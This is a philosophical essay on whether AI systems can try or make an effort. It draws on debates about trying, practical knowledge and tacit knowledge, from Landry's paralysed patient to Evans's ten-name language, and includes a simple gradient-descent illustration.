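# Whether AI systems can try or make an effort, and what tacit knowledge of a goal would require

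## What it means to try, and why the question arises for machines

Trying is a basic notion in the philosophy of action, which studies how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them. When we say that someone tried to open a door, we connect something she did with a result, the open door, without saying whether the door opened. People now also say that a Go program tried to win, or that a chatbot did not try hard enough, but it is far from clear what would have to be true of the machine for such a remark to be literally correct. The available answers come mostly from arguments about human beings, several of which go back to the case of a single nineteenth-century patient.

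In 1855 the French physician Octave Landry described a man who had lost the feeling of movement in his limbs. With his eyes shut, the man could move a limb on request, but he could not say how far it had moved, or whether it had moved at all. When Landry prevented the movement, the patient noticed nothing and supposed that the limb had reached the position he intended. William James quoted this result in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. Landry's account ends with the patient's false belief, but David-Hillel Ruben's version in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying* continues until the blindfold comes off and the patient is surprised to find that the limb has not moved.

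Ruben bases his argument on the surprise. A man who only wanted or intended to move his hand would not be astonished to find it still, because people often intend things and then, out of weakness or inertia, never start. His surprise makes sense if he had already set about moving it. Ruben concludes that the man did try, and that the trying was complete even though the hand never moved. James had reached much the same view of willing. When he wills to write, his hand writes, and when he wills to sneeze, no sneeze follows, but he thinks the second is as good an example of willing as the first.

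One objection is that the patient could have been wrong about having tried, since a false belief that he had tried would have left him just as surprised. Ruben replies that anyone who believes he has tried has tried, a thesis he calls incorrigibility. He does not defend the thesis in the paper, and leaves it to the objector to explain how an otherwise rational man could make such a mistake. The case depends heavily on this undefended premise, because it rests entirely on the patient's own conviction.

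One might also suspect that the patient did perform an ordinary bodily action by pushing against the doctor's hand. Ruben grants that muscles may contract in such cases. Kirk Ludwig's *Let me go and try* changes the example to remove the contraction. Someone secretly injects you with succinylcholine, a drug that blocks nerve signals to the muscles. You decide to raise your arm and set about it, but no muscle twitches. You still seem to have tried. The philosopher George Wilson, whose view Ruben discusses, would count the electrical and chemical activity in the paralysed person's brain as an action that person performs. Ruben replies that this activity is a precondition of acting and that nobody performs it, which seems more plausible.

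Ludwig's own solution is deflationary. He treats "she tried to raise her arm" as short for "she did something with the intention of raising her arm", where "did something" is a placeholder that a different verb can fill on each occasion. In the drug case, the placeholder stands only for her intention beginning to take effect. On this view, there is no special inner event of trying to find in the brain. The same would hold of a computer. A search through its workings might reveal whatever makes it true that the computer tried, without revealing a component that is the trying itself.

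### How far the word reaches

Landry's patient failed, but philosophers also dispute whether people who succeed without difficulty try. The dispute starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in section 622 of *Philosophical Investigations* that "When I raise my arm I do not usually try to raise it." On this view, the word "try" applies when something hinders the action, as when the arm is numb or someone is holding it. Robert Audi has more recently defended a similar view. If they are right, a machine that does its job smoothly does not try to do it, and only one that has difficulty could be trying.

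According to Holguín and Lederman's *Trying without fail* (2024), Paul Grice gave the standard reply in lectures in 1967. It relies on the difference between what a sentence states and what a speaker conveys by choosing it. If you tell me that Ann tried to raise her arm, I will gather that she failed or had trouble, because otherwise you would have told me that she raised it. If she in fact raised it without any trouble, you have misled me, but what you said is true. The remark is odd because of how conversation works, so its oddness is no evidence that she didn't try.

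Brian O'Shaughnessy adds the example of "The president is sober this morning", which is odd to announce but presumably true, and would be the right thing to say to someone who insisted that the president was drunk at breakfast. *Are you trying?*, a blog post by a philosopher who studies expert skill, questions whether the comparison helps. The remark about the president is odd because it suggests that the president is drunk on other mornings, which would be shocking. "He tried to toast his bagel" is odd too, but nobody would be shocked to learn that on other mornings he just toasts it. This shows that the two sentences are odd for different reasons, but O'Shaughnessy needs only the weaker point that a true sentence can be odd to say.

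His positive argument is that failure is always possible, so setting about something is always distinct from achieving it, and to set about something is to try to do it. Jennifer Hornsby illustrates this with an onlooker. Say a man flicks a switch to turn on a lamp, as he does every evening, while a neighbour who believes that the bulb has blown watches from the doorway. "He's trying to turn on the light", she says, and the light comes on. Although she was wrong about the bulb, she seems to have been right that he was trying, and his success gives her no reason to take the remark back. But her doubt cannot have changed what he was doing, so he also tries on the evenings when nobody is watching. The same reasoning applies to anything that anyone does intentionally.

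A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that the neighbour spoke reasonably but falsely, since the obstacle she had in mind did not exist. An example of Arthur Danto's that Hornsby likes shows the problem with this reply. I dial Jones's number and get no answer, so I say that I will try again. I dial again and Jones picks up. I did nothing differently the second time. Anyone who holds that I tried on the first call but not on the second must say that the difference depends on whether Jones was at home. Hornsby calls the onlooker's testimony persuasive only "defeasibly perhaps", but it is hard to see where the argument goes wrong if "try" means only what the neighbour meant by it.

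### Trying at all and trying hard

*Are you trying?* describes a parent who must ring a teacher to get out of a cupcake sale, rings once, reaches nobody and gives up. The spouse says, "You didn't even try." The parent could answer "True, I wasn't motivated" or "Yes I did, but not very hard", and the paper raises the question of whether anything could settle which answer is correct. Both can be correct if "try" has two senses. In the permissive sense, to try is to do anything at all towards a result, however easy it is and whether or not it succeeds. In the demanding sense, which people sometimes intend, to try is to put in real effort, so someone can win at tennis "without even trying".

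Holguín and Lederman argue that "try" has a permissive sense, which doesn't require effort. You know that you can raise your arm without effort. You also know that if you tried to raise it you would succeed, whether or not you put any effort into it. The second piece of knowledge would make no sense if trying always took effort. They leave open whether the demanding uses, which do imply effort, come from an ambiguity in the word or from what speakers convey in context. The two senses raise different questions about machines. Whether a Go program can try to win is a question about trying in the permissive sense. Someone who complains that a chatbot did not try hard enough assumes that it can try in that sense, and is also judging its effort.

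Trying also differs from effort in that it can be effortless. Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, points out that you can try to cool a room by leaving the window open, which takes no effort, whereas effortless striving makes little sense. He concludes that every effort is a trying but not the reverse. Trying can also occur without a feeling of effort. Ruben quotes a 1982 report of a patient who could not move his fingers and knew what he was trying to do, but felt no effort in it. James's paralysed man, by contrast, "tries harder", and on James's account he feels his frown, his heaving chest and his other fist clenching, while the paralysed arm does not move. Theories of effort disagree over whether it is a force, a use of resources or a feeling of this kind. Massin thinks that a definition should not exclude robots merely because they lack muscles or a cortex.

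In the permissive sense, trying doesn't require movement, difficulty or effort, and Holguín and Lederman think it requires even less than that suggests. They think you can try to push over a brick wall that you are certain will stand, for example to show shareholders how strong your company's walls are. If the wall fell, you could not plausibly say you had only been pretending to try, and pretending would have made the demonstration a fraud. They also hold that a person can try to do something without intending to do it. Ludwig agrees with them about the wall but not about intention, because on his analysis trying is doing something with an intention.

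In Michael Bratman's test case, a woman plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and steers a missile towards a target in each. She knows that she cannot hit both targets and that a hit in one game shuts down the other. Bratman says that she is trying to hit each target, because each one separately guides the hand on that side. Yet she cannot rationally intend to hit each, because she knows she cannot hit both. On this view, guidance by a target would be enough for trying, even without a matching intention. Ludwig replies that guidance is not enough. He imagines changing the rules so that she loses unless she hits both. She still steers each missile separately, but a single hit would now give her nothing she was trying for, not even in part. The dispute matters a good deal for machines, because it is much easier to show that a target guides a program than that the program intends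 anything.

### What training leaves in a network

These questions arise mostly about neural networks. A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a stored number, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. The stored numbers are the *weights*. A modern chatbot's network has billions of them or more, and they stay fixed while it runs. The intermediate numbers it computes from an input are its *activations*, and they change with the input.

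Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers usually start with random ones, run the network on an example and use a formula to measure how far the output falls short of what they want. They call this shortfall the loss, L. Calculus shows, for each weight w, which way a small change would reduce L, and a training program moves the weight a little in that direction:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. Suppose the input is 2, the engineer wants an output of 6, and the loss is the squared error. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope ∂L/∂w is −16, so with η at 0.1 the weight rises to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. A few more steps bring the weight very close to 3. Real training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples. For a game-playing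 system, engineers often replace the correct answer with a *reward*, such as a point for each win, and adjust the weights so that moves that led to reward become more likely.

After training, the little network contains the number 3. The desired answer, the formula for the error and the instruction to reduce it were all in the training program, not in the network. Nobody would say that the network wants its output to be near 6. The training target also doesn't determine what the network will do with other inputs. An engineer who wanted a network that triples its input could have used this example, and so could one who wanted a network that adds four. Given 5, the network returns 15, but the second engineer wanted 9.

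A large network can do much more than a multiplication. Its weights may give rise to a state that represents winning and selects moves accordingly, because such a state would help earn the reward. But a large enough collection of habits, each suited to some kind of position, might earn it too, and the training program adjusts weights by their effect on the score, regardless of how the network chooses its moves. Similarly, natural selection favoured squirrels that left descendants, but a squirrel can bury nuts without any thought of descendants. Training a system towards a target therefore does not by itself make that target the system's goal, if "goal" means the result at which its behaviour is directed. The system may have acquired that goal, a different one, or none.

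Some goals reach a network through its input. If a user types an instruction to win a game, the activations can carry that goal from there. The harder case is a goal that no instruction mentions and that only training could have put there. Because weights affect behaviour only through the activations they help to produce, researchers can look for such a goal by changing an internal state and seeing how the network's behaviour changes.

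### Four things that trying might require

The strongest requirement anyone might place on trying, in the permissive sense, is explicit awareness, which means that the person knows she is trying, and what she is trying to do, in a form she could state or use in reasoning. Ruben holds a similar view, that anyone who tries to do something believes he has tried to do it. Ludwig too thinks that people generally know what they intend and that exceptions need a special explanation. Landry's patient easily meets the requirement, since he could have told the doctor exactly what he was trying to do. But his case doesn't show that the requirement is correct, because a patient who tried without knowing it would not have been surprised when he opened his eyes, and the doctor would have had nothing to record.

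On a weaker view, trying requires only tacit knowledge of the goal. The agent has a state that carries information about the result and guides behaviour towards it, but need not be able to put this into words, much as fluent speakers follow grammatical rules they could not state. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes such knowledge from a mere knack. If tacit knowledge is enough, a network that cannot report its aims, or reports them wrongly, might still be trying to achieve them.

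Someone could also argue that trying requires guidance by a goal but not knowledge of it. The setting on a thermostat is an internal state that steers the heating towards a certain temperature, but few people would say that the thermostat knows what that temperature is. Bratman's reading of the two video games gives this view some support, since he uses guidance by a target to explain what others explain by intention. However, his player is a person who knows a great deal about both targets, so the example does not show that something like a thermostat can try.

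On the least demanding proposal, a system tries to bring about a result if its behaviour keeps tending towards that result as circumstances change, whatever is going on inside it. A competent Go program meets this condition. The person whose arm the drug has paralysed does not, because that person tries to move the arm but shows no behaviour at all. A defender can reply that trying depends on what the person *would* do if nothing were in the way, and Ludwig reports that Ruben has elsewhere analysed trying along these lines. Ruben's version, however, refers to the agent's attitudes and to what she would do intentionally, and a purely behavioural account cannot appeal to either. Without them, the account implies that a thermostat with a cut wire is trying to heat the house just as Landry's patient was trying to move his limb.

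## Ten carbon copies made unknowingly, and whether people who try must know it

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of action, described a man who writes on a stack of pages with carbon paper between them, which copies his writing onto the pages underneath. He presses hard because he wants ten legible copies. Ten is a lot for carbon paper, so he isn't confident that his writing is reaching the bottom page. If it is, Davidson thinks the man is making ten copies intentionally, because he is pressing hard in order to make them, even though he doesn't know that he is making them. In a 1971 essay, Davidson adds that "all he knows is that he is trying."

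The case is a problem for Elizabeth Anscombe's claim in *Intention* (1957) that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, and knows this without observing herself. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge *practical knowledge*. If you ask a man why he is sawing a plank and he answers that he didn't realise he was sawing one, you will doubt that he was doing it intentionally. *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment* gives the example of someone who is building a Lego penguin when his sister rings. He can tell her what he is doing without looking at the pieces, even though he has to look at them to build the penguin.

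If we add Anscombe's doctrine to Ludwig's analysis of trying, we get an argument that people who try must know it:

1. To try to achieve a result is to do something with the intention of achieving it.
2. Anyone who acts with an intention knows what she is doing.
3. So anyone who tries to achieve a result knows what she is doing, and therefore knows that she is trying to achieve it.

Davidson's case shows that someone can act with an intention without knowing that he is carrying it out. The copier intends to make ten copies and is making them, but he doesn't know that he is. This defeats an argument for the claim that people who try must know they are trying. It doesn't refute the claim itself, because the copier has no doubt that he is trying.

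A natural repair is to claim only that people know what they intend. The copier is then no longer a counterexample, because he knows that he intends to make ten copies. The repaired argument also covers people who try but perform no action, like the person whose arm the drug has paralysed, since they presumably know what they intend too. Ludwig relies on this kind of knowledge when he argues against the old theory that an inner act of will comes before every bodily movement. He finds in himself no intentions to perform acts of will, and he takes this as evidence that there are none. But he allows for exceptions, so the repaired argument shows only that people who try usually know it, and leaves open whether they always do.

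Davidson was also less hostile to Anscombe than his example suggests. According to Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, Davidson denied that a person knows her action under every description she intends it to satisfy, but accepted that she knows it under at least one. The copier is a counterexample to the first claim, but he does know that he is writing and pressing hard. Similarly, when Davidson ties his shoelaces, he may not know how his fingers move, but he knows that he is moving them in whatever way is needed to tie the laces. Hunter points out that Anscombe allowed for the same sort of ignorance. She thought that people often act for pleasure or for their health and get neither, and that error is rare only about the more immediate descriptions of what they are doing.

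### Whether the copier makes the copies intentionally

Some of Anscombe's recent defenders concede nothing to Davidson. As Piñeros Glasscock explains in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, they distinguish doing something from finishing it. A stone can be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if somebody stops it halfway. Similarly, a man can be making ten copies even if he never finishes all ten. Michael Thompson argues that in ordinary life the copier can lift the pages, see that the tenth is blank and write it out again. These steps are all part of making ten copies, so he can know from the start that he is making them, even if his first attempt falls short.

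The same distinction helps with an objection that Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, considers more powerful than Davidson's. The objection is that while a person is acting, it is not yet settled whether she will succeed, so a belief that she will succeed isn't yet true and so can't be knowledge. But Anscombe says the person knows that she is doing it, which can be true now whatever happens later.

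The difficult case is a copier who has one chance and may not check the pages. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket. He may well produce ten copies, but he does so intentionally only in the sense that a lottery winner wins intentionally. Will Small says that such a man can only "give it a shot and hope for the best". The comparison seems too harsh, since the tenth copy is legible because he pressed hard, and buying a ticket takes no comparable skill. But even if Thompson is right, the copier is trying to make ten copies, because to give something a shot is to try to do it, and a person who buys a lottery ticket in the hope of winning is trying to win. Both sides can therefore agree that people try to bring about results without knowing that they are bringing them about.

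The same point applies to a runner described in *Really Trying or Merely Trying* (Faulkner, 2014), who wants to finish a five-kilometre race in under twenty minutes. To do so she must average less than four minutes a kilometre, and she cannot feel whether she is running that fast. She needs a watch or a roadside marker to find out, but she doesn't need one to know what pace she is trying to keep.

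*Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment* defends Anscombe with a related distinction. An agent knows what he is up to without looking, but he has to look, as anyone else would, to know whether it is working. This is a sensible thing to say about the copier, but "what he is up to" sounds very much like "what he is trying to do". If that is what it means, then the practical knowledge that survives Davidson's example is knowledge of trying, and Anscombe's doctrine depends entirely on the claim that people who try know that they are trying.

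Ludwig describes a case in which someone might be wrong about whether he is trying. A man saw somebody flap his arms in front of a door, which then opened for an unrelated reason. The next day he flaps his own arms in front of the door and, if asked, will say that he is trying to open it. An onlooker might reply that he only thinks he is trying, because flapping one's arms has nothing to do with opening doors. Ludwig leaves the question open. If the onlooker is right, a person can believe that he is trying when he isn't, and Ruben's incorrigibility thesis is false. It seems more natural to say that the man is trying in a hopeless way. Either way, the case doesn't refute the awareness requirement, because a counterexample would have to be someone who is trying and doesn't know it.

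### Tongues, turn signals and primed students

Brian O'Shaughnessy thought that people can act without being aware of it. While you are absorbed in a book, your tongue may be moving idly in your mouth, and you may notice only when something draws your attention to it. You are the one moving your tongue, and you can stop at once, so the movement is not a spasm. But you had no purpose in moving it, and you did not move it intentionally under any description. O'Shaughnessy called such movements *sub-intentional acts* and held that they still involve trying. If so, they are counterexamples both to the awareness requirement and to Ludwig's analysis, since you would be trying without any intention.

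But it is hard to say what the reader was trying to do. Ludwig observes that the verb "try" needs a completion, since nobody can try without trying to do something. The only available completion is "to move her tongue", and she had no more interest in moving it than in keeping it still. Even trying in the permissive sense is directed at a result, and she wasn't moving her tongue to achieve one. O'Shaughnessy found a trying here because of his general theory that every bodily action contains one. Without that theory, the reader seems to have acted without trying.

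People can also know about their own sub-intentional acts. Faulkner gives the example of shifting your weight in a chair. You don't do it intentionally, but he thinks you can know that you are doing it without working it out from anything, because you feel yourself shifting. This may overstate how much people know, since they don't always have the knowledge that is available to them. Still, the example suggests that O'Shaughnessy's reader is unaware of the act because they aren't paying attention to it.

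Habits provide better examples, because habitual actions usually have a purpose. Piñeros Glasscock reports an example of Sarah Paul's in which an absent-minded driver signals a left turn without realising it. Unlike the movement of the tongue, the signal has a purpose, which is to tell other drivers where the car is going. The driver seems to have been trying to signal, at least in the permissive sense. A defender of the awareness requirement might answer that we can know something without thinking about it, as you knew your own address a minute ago. On this view the driver knew that she was signalling and could have said so if asked. But in Paul's version she would have had to look at the dashboard to find out, and what she learned by looking would not be the knowledge without observation that Anscombe had in mind.

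The answer works better for some of Holguín and Lederman's examples. Tennis players try to put spin on the ball, musicians try to play in tune and writers try to spell words correctly, often without thinking about it. Holguín and Lederman conclude that not all trying is conscious, which seems right. But if you stopped a violinist and asked whether she had been trying to play in tune, she would say "of course" without having to listen to a recording, so she knew what she was trying to do even though she wasn't thinking about it.

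Psychologists have looked for more dramatic cases. In experiments published in 2001, John Bargh and colleagues gave students a word-search puzzle, followed by other puzzles. For some students, the hidden words included words about achievement, such as "win" and "succeed", while the others searched for neutral words. The students who had seen the achievement words did better on the puzzles that followed, and in a later experiment they were more likely to keep working after a signal to stop. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, the students did not seem to realise that the first puzzle had influenced them. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well, which the students pursued without knowing it.

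Other psychologists dispute the finding. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues published two experiments that repeated the procedure. They found no effect in either, even after adding the delay that Bargh's group had reported to make the effect stronger. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled many experiments in which people saw words and then did something, and it found a small average effect on behaviour. But the average covers a wide range of procedures, so it doesn't settle whether the word-search result is real.

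Even if the effect is real, it shows less about trying than it seems to. The students knew that they were doing a puzzle and trying to find words, and most of them would presumably have said they were trying to do well. They didn't know why they were trying as hard as they were, but people often don't know what has made them try harder. Someone who is irritable because she skipped lunch may play more aggressive tennis without making the connection, and she still knows that she is trying to win. To refute the awareness requirement, the researchers would have needed students who were working towards some result and sincerely denied that they were.

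### Trying without belief, desire or intention

A person can tell immediately from her intention what she is trying to do, but only if trying comes with an intention. Holguín and Lederman deny that it does, and they also deny that it comes with the beliefs and desires one would expect. Someone who tries for a hole-in-one doesn't have to believe that she will get it, or even that she probably will. They argue that a person who tries need not even think success possible, since you can try to push over a brick wall while certain that it will stand.

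In *Trying*, McGinn takes the opposite view, that someone who knows she cannot jump to the moon cannot try to. She can try to jump some of the way, or act the part of someone trying to get there, but "the will acts only with the permission of belief". He also argues that if you see your arm going up by itself and believe that nothing could stop it, you can't try to raise it, because there is nothing left for you to attempt. O'Shaughnessy's position lies between McGinn's and Holguín and Lederman's. As Faulkner reports it, a person must conceive of what she tries to do as at least a remote possibility.

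McGinn's moon example is persuasive, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Holguín and Lederman ask you to try to lift a rock while staying still. You will probably say that you can't even try. Then they ask you to try to lift it using only your mind, and most people find this easy. They stare at the rock, screw up their faces and imagine it rising. Your belief about whether the rock would move hasn't changed, but you have now thought of something that would count as trying. Trying may seem impossible in the moon example because it is similarly hard to think of anything that would count as starting.

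Their best case against McGinn comes from geometry. Mathematicians have proved that an angle of 60 degrees can't be divided into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. A teacher who knows the proof can still try to do it at the blackboard, to show the class what goes wrong or to see how close she can get. McGinn could say that she is only trying to get close, but this seems forced if she is working through one construction after another to see where each fails to divide the angle exactly.

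Holguín and Lederman also consider the suggestion that speakers are talking loosely, using "try" to mean "act as if one were trying". They compare the verb "decide". If you are certain that the wall will stand, it is odd to say that you have decided to push it over, although you could say that you will act as if you had decided to. So listeners don't hear "decide" as "act as if one had decided". Anyone who makes the suggestion would have to explain why listeners are so much more generous with "try".

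You can try to do something without wanting to succeed, just as you can try without believing that you might. Suppose that the wall would crush a priceless work of art if it fell. You might push it for exercise, hoping very much that it stays up, and be willing to push only because you are sure that it will. In another of their examples, success is unlikely but possible. You are playing chess with a friend who is much better than you and has a 99 per cent chance of winning. He will be devastated if he loses, and just as devastated if he catches you not trying your hardest. You don't care who wins. The kindest thing you can do is try your hardest to beat him, though there is no sense in which you want to.

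Holguín and Lederman say that you don't intend to win either. Ludwig has to disagree, and he discusses a similar case in which someone promises you a million euros for trying to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not you manage it. You have an excellent reason to try, and apparently none to run that fast. Ludwig answers that the money also gives you a reason to intend to run that fast, because you can't earn it without trying, and you can't try without intending. He grants that it would be strange to tell the friend across the chessboard "I intend to beat you". But he thinks it would be strange because it suggests that you think you have a good chance of winning, and that this suggestion has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

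This defence is consistent, but it leaves intention with rather little content. Ludwig's chess player intends to win, though she doesn't expect to, doesn't want to and would be sorry if she did. The two sides agree about everything that happens at the board. She looks for moves that lead to checkmate, rejects moves that don't, and changes her plan when her friend replies. Ludwig calls this an intention to win, and Holguín and Lederman call it trying to win without intending to. Both accounts require that winning guides her choice of moves.

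O'Shaughnessy's own definition, from 1973, has a different fault. He proposed that trying to do something means doing whatever you think is necessary for it, given favorable circumstances, and doing so for that purpose. Holguín and Lederman imagine a wall with a weak section that would give way at a touch and a strong section that no one could move. You know that you would have to push the weak section to push the wall over, but you push the strong one to show that the wall can't be pushed over from there. You are trying to push the wall over even though you know you aren't doing what is necessary, so the definition wrongly excludes this case.

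Nobody in these examples tries without knowing it. The chess player and the teacher at the blackboard know better than most people what they are trying to do, because they had to think about the effects of trying separately from the effects of succeeding. Holguín and Lederman call the capacity for this kind of trying a mark of cognitive sophistication, and they suspect that in much of the animal kingdom trying is a reliable sign of belief, desire and intention. So human beings can try to do something without the corresponding attitudes, but the clearest cases are those in which they are most self-aware.

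The remaining question is how the person must think of the result. Suppose a police officer is trying to intimidate a man who is talking back to him, and the man happens to be a Harvard professor. Ludwig says it doesn't follow that the officer is trying to intimidate a Harvard professor, because what someone is trying to do depends on how he thinks of it. An example from Holguín and Lederman seems to point the other way. A bear escapes from a zoo and puts a girl's smartphone in its mouth, and her uncle shouts that the bear is trying to eat his niece's smartphone. He is right, although the bear has no idea what a smartphone or a niece is. Both judgments are reasonable, because we sometimes describe what an agent is after in our own words and sometimes as the agent sees it. Reports like the uncle's can be true of an agent that could not understand them, so they are poor evidence of what the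 agent knows about its goal.

### Trying to try, and falling asleep

If trying is something that people do, it ought to be possible to try to do it. McGinn lists trying, along with believing and desiring, among the things that nobody can try to do. Ludwig also says that he cannot try to try, and O'Shaughnessy thought the idea made no sense. Holguín and Lederman disagree, arguing that trying to try to do something is the same as trying to do it.

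Their argument starts from how odd it would be to separate trying from trying to try. If someone asks whether you tried to lift the rock with your mind, you can hardly answer "No, but I tried to try." You might have failed to lift the rock, but it is difficult to imagine failing to try because you screwed up your face the wrong way. In the other direction, if someone says that you should try to try something impossible because it is liberating, you can follow the advice by going out and pushing on the wall, without any preliminary step.

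The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Ludwig says "I am trying to try to open the door" sounds odd because the first steps towards trying to open it are just the first steps towards opening it, so the longer phrase describes nothing new. Holguín and Lederman could say the same thing in support of their thesis. Both sides deny that a person can try to try to do something without trying to do it. They disagree about whether, given this, the longer sentence is true or merely pointless.

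One objection that Holguín and Lederman discuss directly concerns awareness. A yoga teacher tells her students not to try to breathe from the diaphragm, but to let it happen naturally. One student can't manage this and breathes from the diaphragm in a strained, deliberate way. He seems to be trying to breathe that way without trying to try, since he is doing his best to follow the instruction. They reply that anyone who finds this convincing is probably reading "try" as "consciously try". The student did not consciously try to consciously try, but they think that on the permissive reading it no longer seems obvious that he wasn't trying to try.

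From the same thesis Holguín and Lederman argue that all trying is intentional. When someone does something unintentionally, they say, either he wasn't trying to do it or he tried and succeeded by a fluke. Neither can be true of trying itself, because whoever tries also tries to try, and that effort cannot fail. Holguín and Lederman take this as a reason to doubt that people always know they are trying. If trying is always intentional, then so is intentionally trying, and so on without end. If every intentional action also brought knowledge of itself, a person who tried to open a door would have an endless series of pieces of knowledge, each about the one before. Philosophers who follow Timothy Williamson deny that anyone has knowledge of that kind about ordinary matters, so they should also deny that acting intentionally always involves knowing what one is doing.

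Williamson's reason for denying it also supports a more direct argument. He holds that you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it. Piñeros Glasscock uses this idea against Anscombe, and thinks it also threatens the weaker view that a person always knows at least what she is trying to do. Suppose a man lies in bed at eleven o'clock trying to remember a name, gradually drifts off, and by twenty past is asleep and no longer trying to do anything. His state of mind barely changes from one second to the next. So if he knows at one second that he is trying, he must still be trying a second later, or he could easily have been wrong. If trying always brings knowledge of trying, he also knows it at that later second, and the same reasoning applies again. After 1,200 steps, it follows that he is still trying at twenty past, when he is asleep. Since he isn't, at some moment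 he must be trying without knowing it.

An admirer of Anscombe can deny that knowledge must be safe from error in this way. *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment* does so because practical knowledge, unlike a witness's knowledge, doesn't track an independent fact. On this view, an agent's knowledge of her action is no accident because it is no accident that she is doing what she intends. This may be a good account of the Lego builder, who is wide awake and skilled at what he is doing. It is less convincing for the man in bed, who is losing track of what he is doing as he gradually stops doing it. Beddor and Pavese are more cautious in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*. They keep a knowledge condition on intentional action but formulate it so that it doesn't imply that people are always in a position to know what state they are in. That would preserve a link between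 knowledge and action without restoring the claim that whoever tries knows that he is trying.

For human beings, then, the awareness requirement holds as a rule with exceptions. If someone is trying to do something, we can expect her to be able to say what it is without looking, and if she can't, we expect an explanation, such as drowsiness or habit. Even Paul's driver, who has to look at the dashboard to find out that she is signalling, knows how to signal and what signals are for, and she formed the habit while learning to drive, when she had to think about it every time.

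## A speaker who cannot state the grammar, and what tacit knowledge requires

Unlike Paul's driver, who first learned in words what she now does without noticing, native speakers learned most of their grammar without ever hearing it put into words. In casual speech, English speakers shorten "Which race do you want to win?" to "Which race do you wanna win?" Most of them would not shorten "Which horse do you want to win?" unless they meant that the horse was the prize, and hardly any of them could say why. The usual explanation in linguistics is that "want" and "to" merge only if nothing belongs between them. Nothing comes between them in the answer to the first question, "I want to win this race", but the horse does in the answer to the second, "I want this horse to win".

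Drayson, in *The psychology of implicit knowledge*, calls knowledge "explicit" only if a person can find it by introspection and state it. By that standard, few speakers have explicit knowledge of the rule about "wanna". The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that speakers nevertheless know such rules tacitly, and that this knowledge explains how they speak. If he is right, a rule can guide someone who could not state it, and perhaps a goal can too.

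The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a difficulty for Chomsky in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). In his example, two sets of rules allow exactly the same English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one set, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up speaking alike. Both sets *fit* what all the boys say, but each set *guides* only the boys who learned from it. Both sets also fit the speech of native speakers, but Quine thought that neither guides native speakers, because a rule guides only people who know it and can state it. Anyone who says that native speakers tacitly follow one set has to explain what makes it that set and not the other, and cannot do so from their speech alone, since it fits both. A chess program presents the same problem, because its moves may fit the goal of winning whether or not that goal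 guides them.

### Ten names and ten predicates

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher of language, replied to Quine in 1981 with an example of a language that has only ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

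One theory of this language simply lists the meanings, with a separate axiom for each of the 100 sentences. One axiom is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, and another is that "Gb" is true if and only if Harry is happy.

Another theory uses the structure of the sentences and needs only 21 axioms. Ten of them are about names, ten are about predicates, and one is about putting them together:

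- "a" refers to John.
- "F" is true of people who are bald.
- A sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the person its name refers to.

We can work out what "Fa" means by starting with the last axiom, which implies that "Fa" is true if and only if "F" is true of the person "a" refers to. Since "a" refers to John and "F" is true of bald people, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The two theories give the same result for all 100 sentences, and a fluent speaker's behaviour fits both.

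Evans held that the two theories differ in what they imply about the causes of a speaker's understanding. As Wright (1986) describes the proposal, a speaker's tacit knowledge consists of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and the right theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions. A speaker who tacitly knows the list has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If she tacitly knows the structured theory, a single state connected with "a" helps her understand all ten sentences about John.

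How a speaker learns the language can show whether she has picked up its structure or memorised a list of sentences. Suppose a teacher explains to her the ten sentences that contain "a" and the ten that contain "F", which makes nineteen because "Fa" is in both groups. She has now met every name and every predicate. If she has picked up the structure, she will understand the other 81 sentences the first time she hears them, but if she has memorised a list, she will need each one explained.

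Loss of understanding can show it too. Suppose a speaker has a stroke and no longer understands the ten sentences about John, but still understands the rest. We would expect this if the stroke destroyed a single state connected with "a". If it instead removed ten entries at random from a list, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate would be about one in 870 billion. This calculation assumes that the entries are scattered around the brain. If the ten about John were stored side by side, one small injury could remove them all. The evidence from learning doesn't have this weakness, because no arrangement of a list would help the pupil understand a sentence that isn't on it.

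The same method can separate theories that are much more alike. We could drop the axiom for combining names with predicates and have each of the ten predicate axioms state how its predicate combines with a name, which leaves twenty axioms. Someone who tacitly knew the 21-axiom theory could lose the one state that combines names with predicates. She would then understand none of the 100 sentences, although she would still know whom each name refers to. No single loss could have that effect on someone who tacitly knew the twenty-axiom theory.

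The British philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general test for tacit knowledge, the shared-cause test. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025), Davies considers a family of responses that follow a common pattern and asks whether some component "operates as a causal common factor" behind all of them. The component has to match the pattern, or the test would be far too easy to pass. For example, a speaker's heartbeat is a common cause of her understanding all 100 sentences, but it has no special connection with the ten about John.

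The test gives Chomsky an answer to Quine. Quine himself said guidance is a matter of cause and effect, and we can investigate the causes of someone's speech even if she can't describe them. If one set of rules matches the causal structure of her understanding and the other doesn't, she follows the first set, even though both fit everything she says.

### Whether such a state is knowledge

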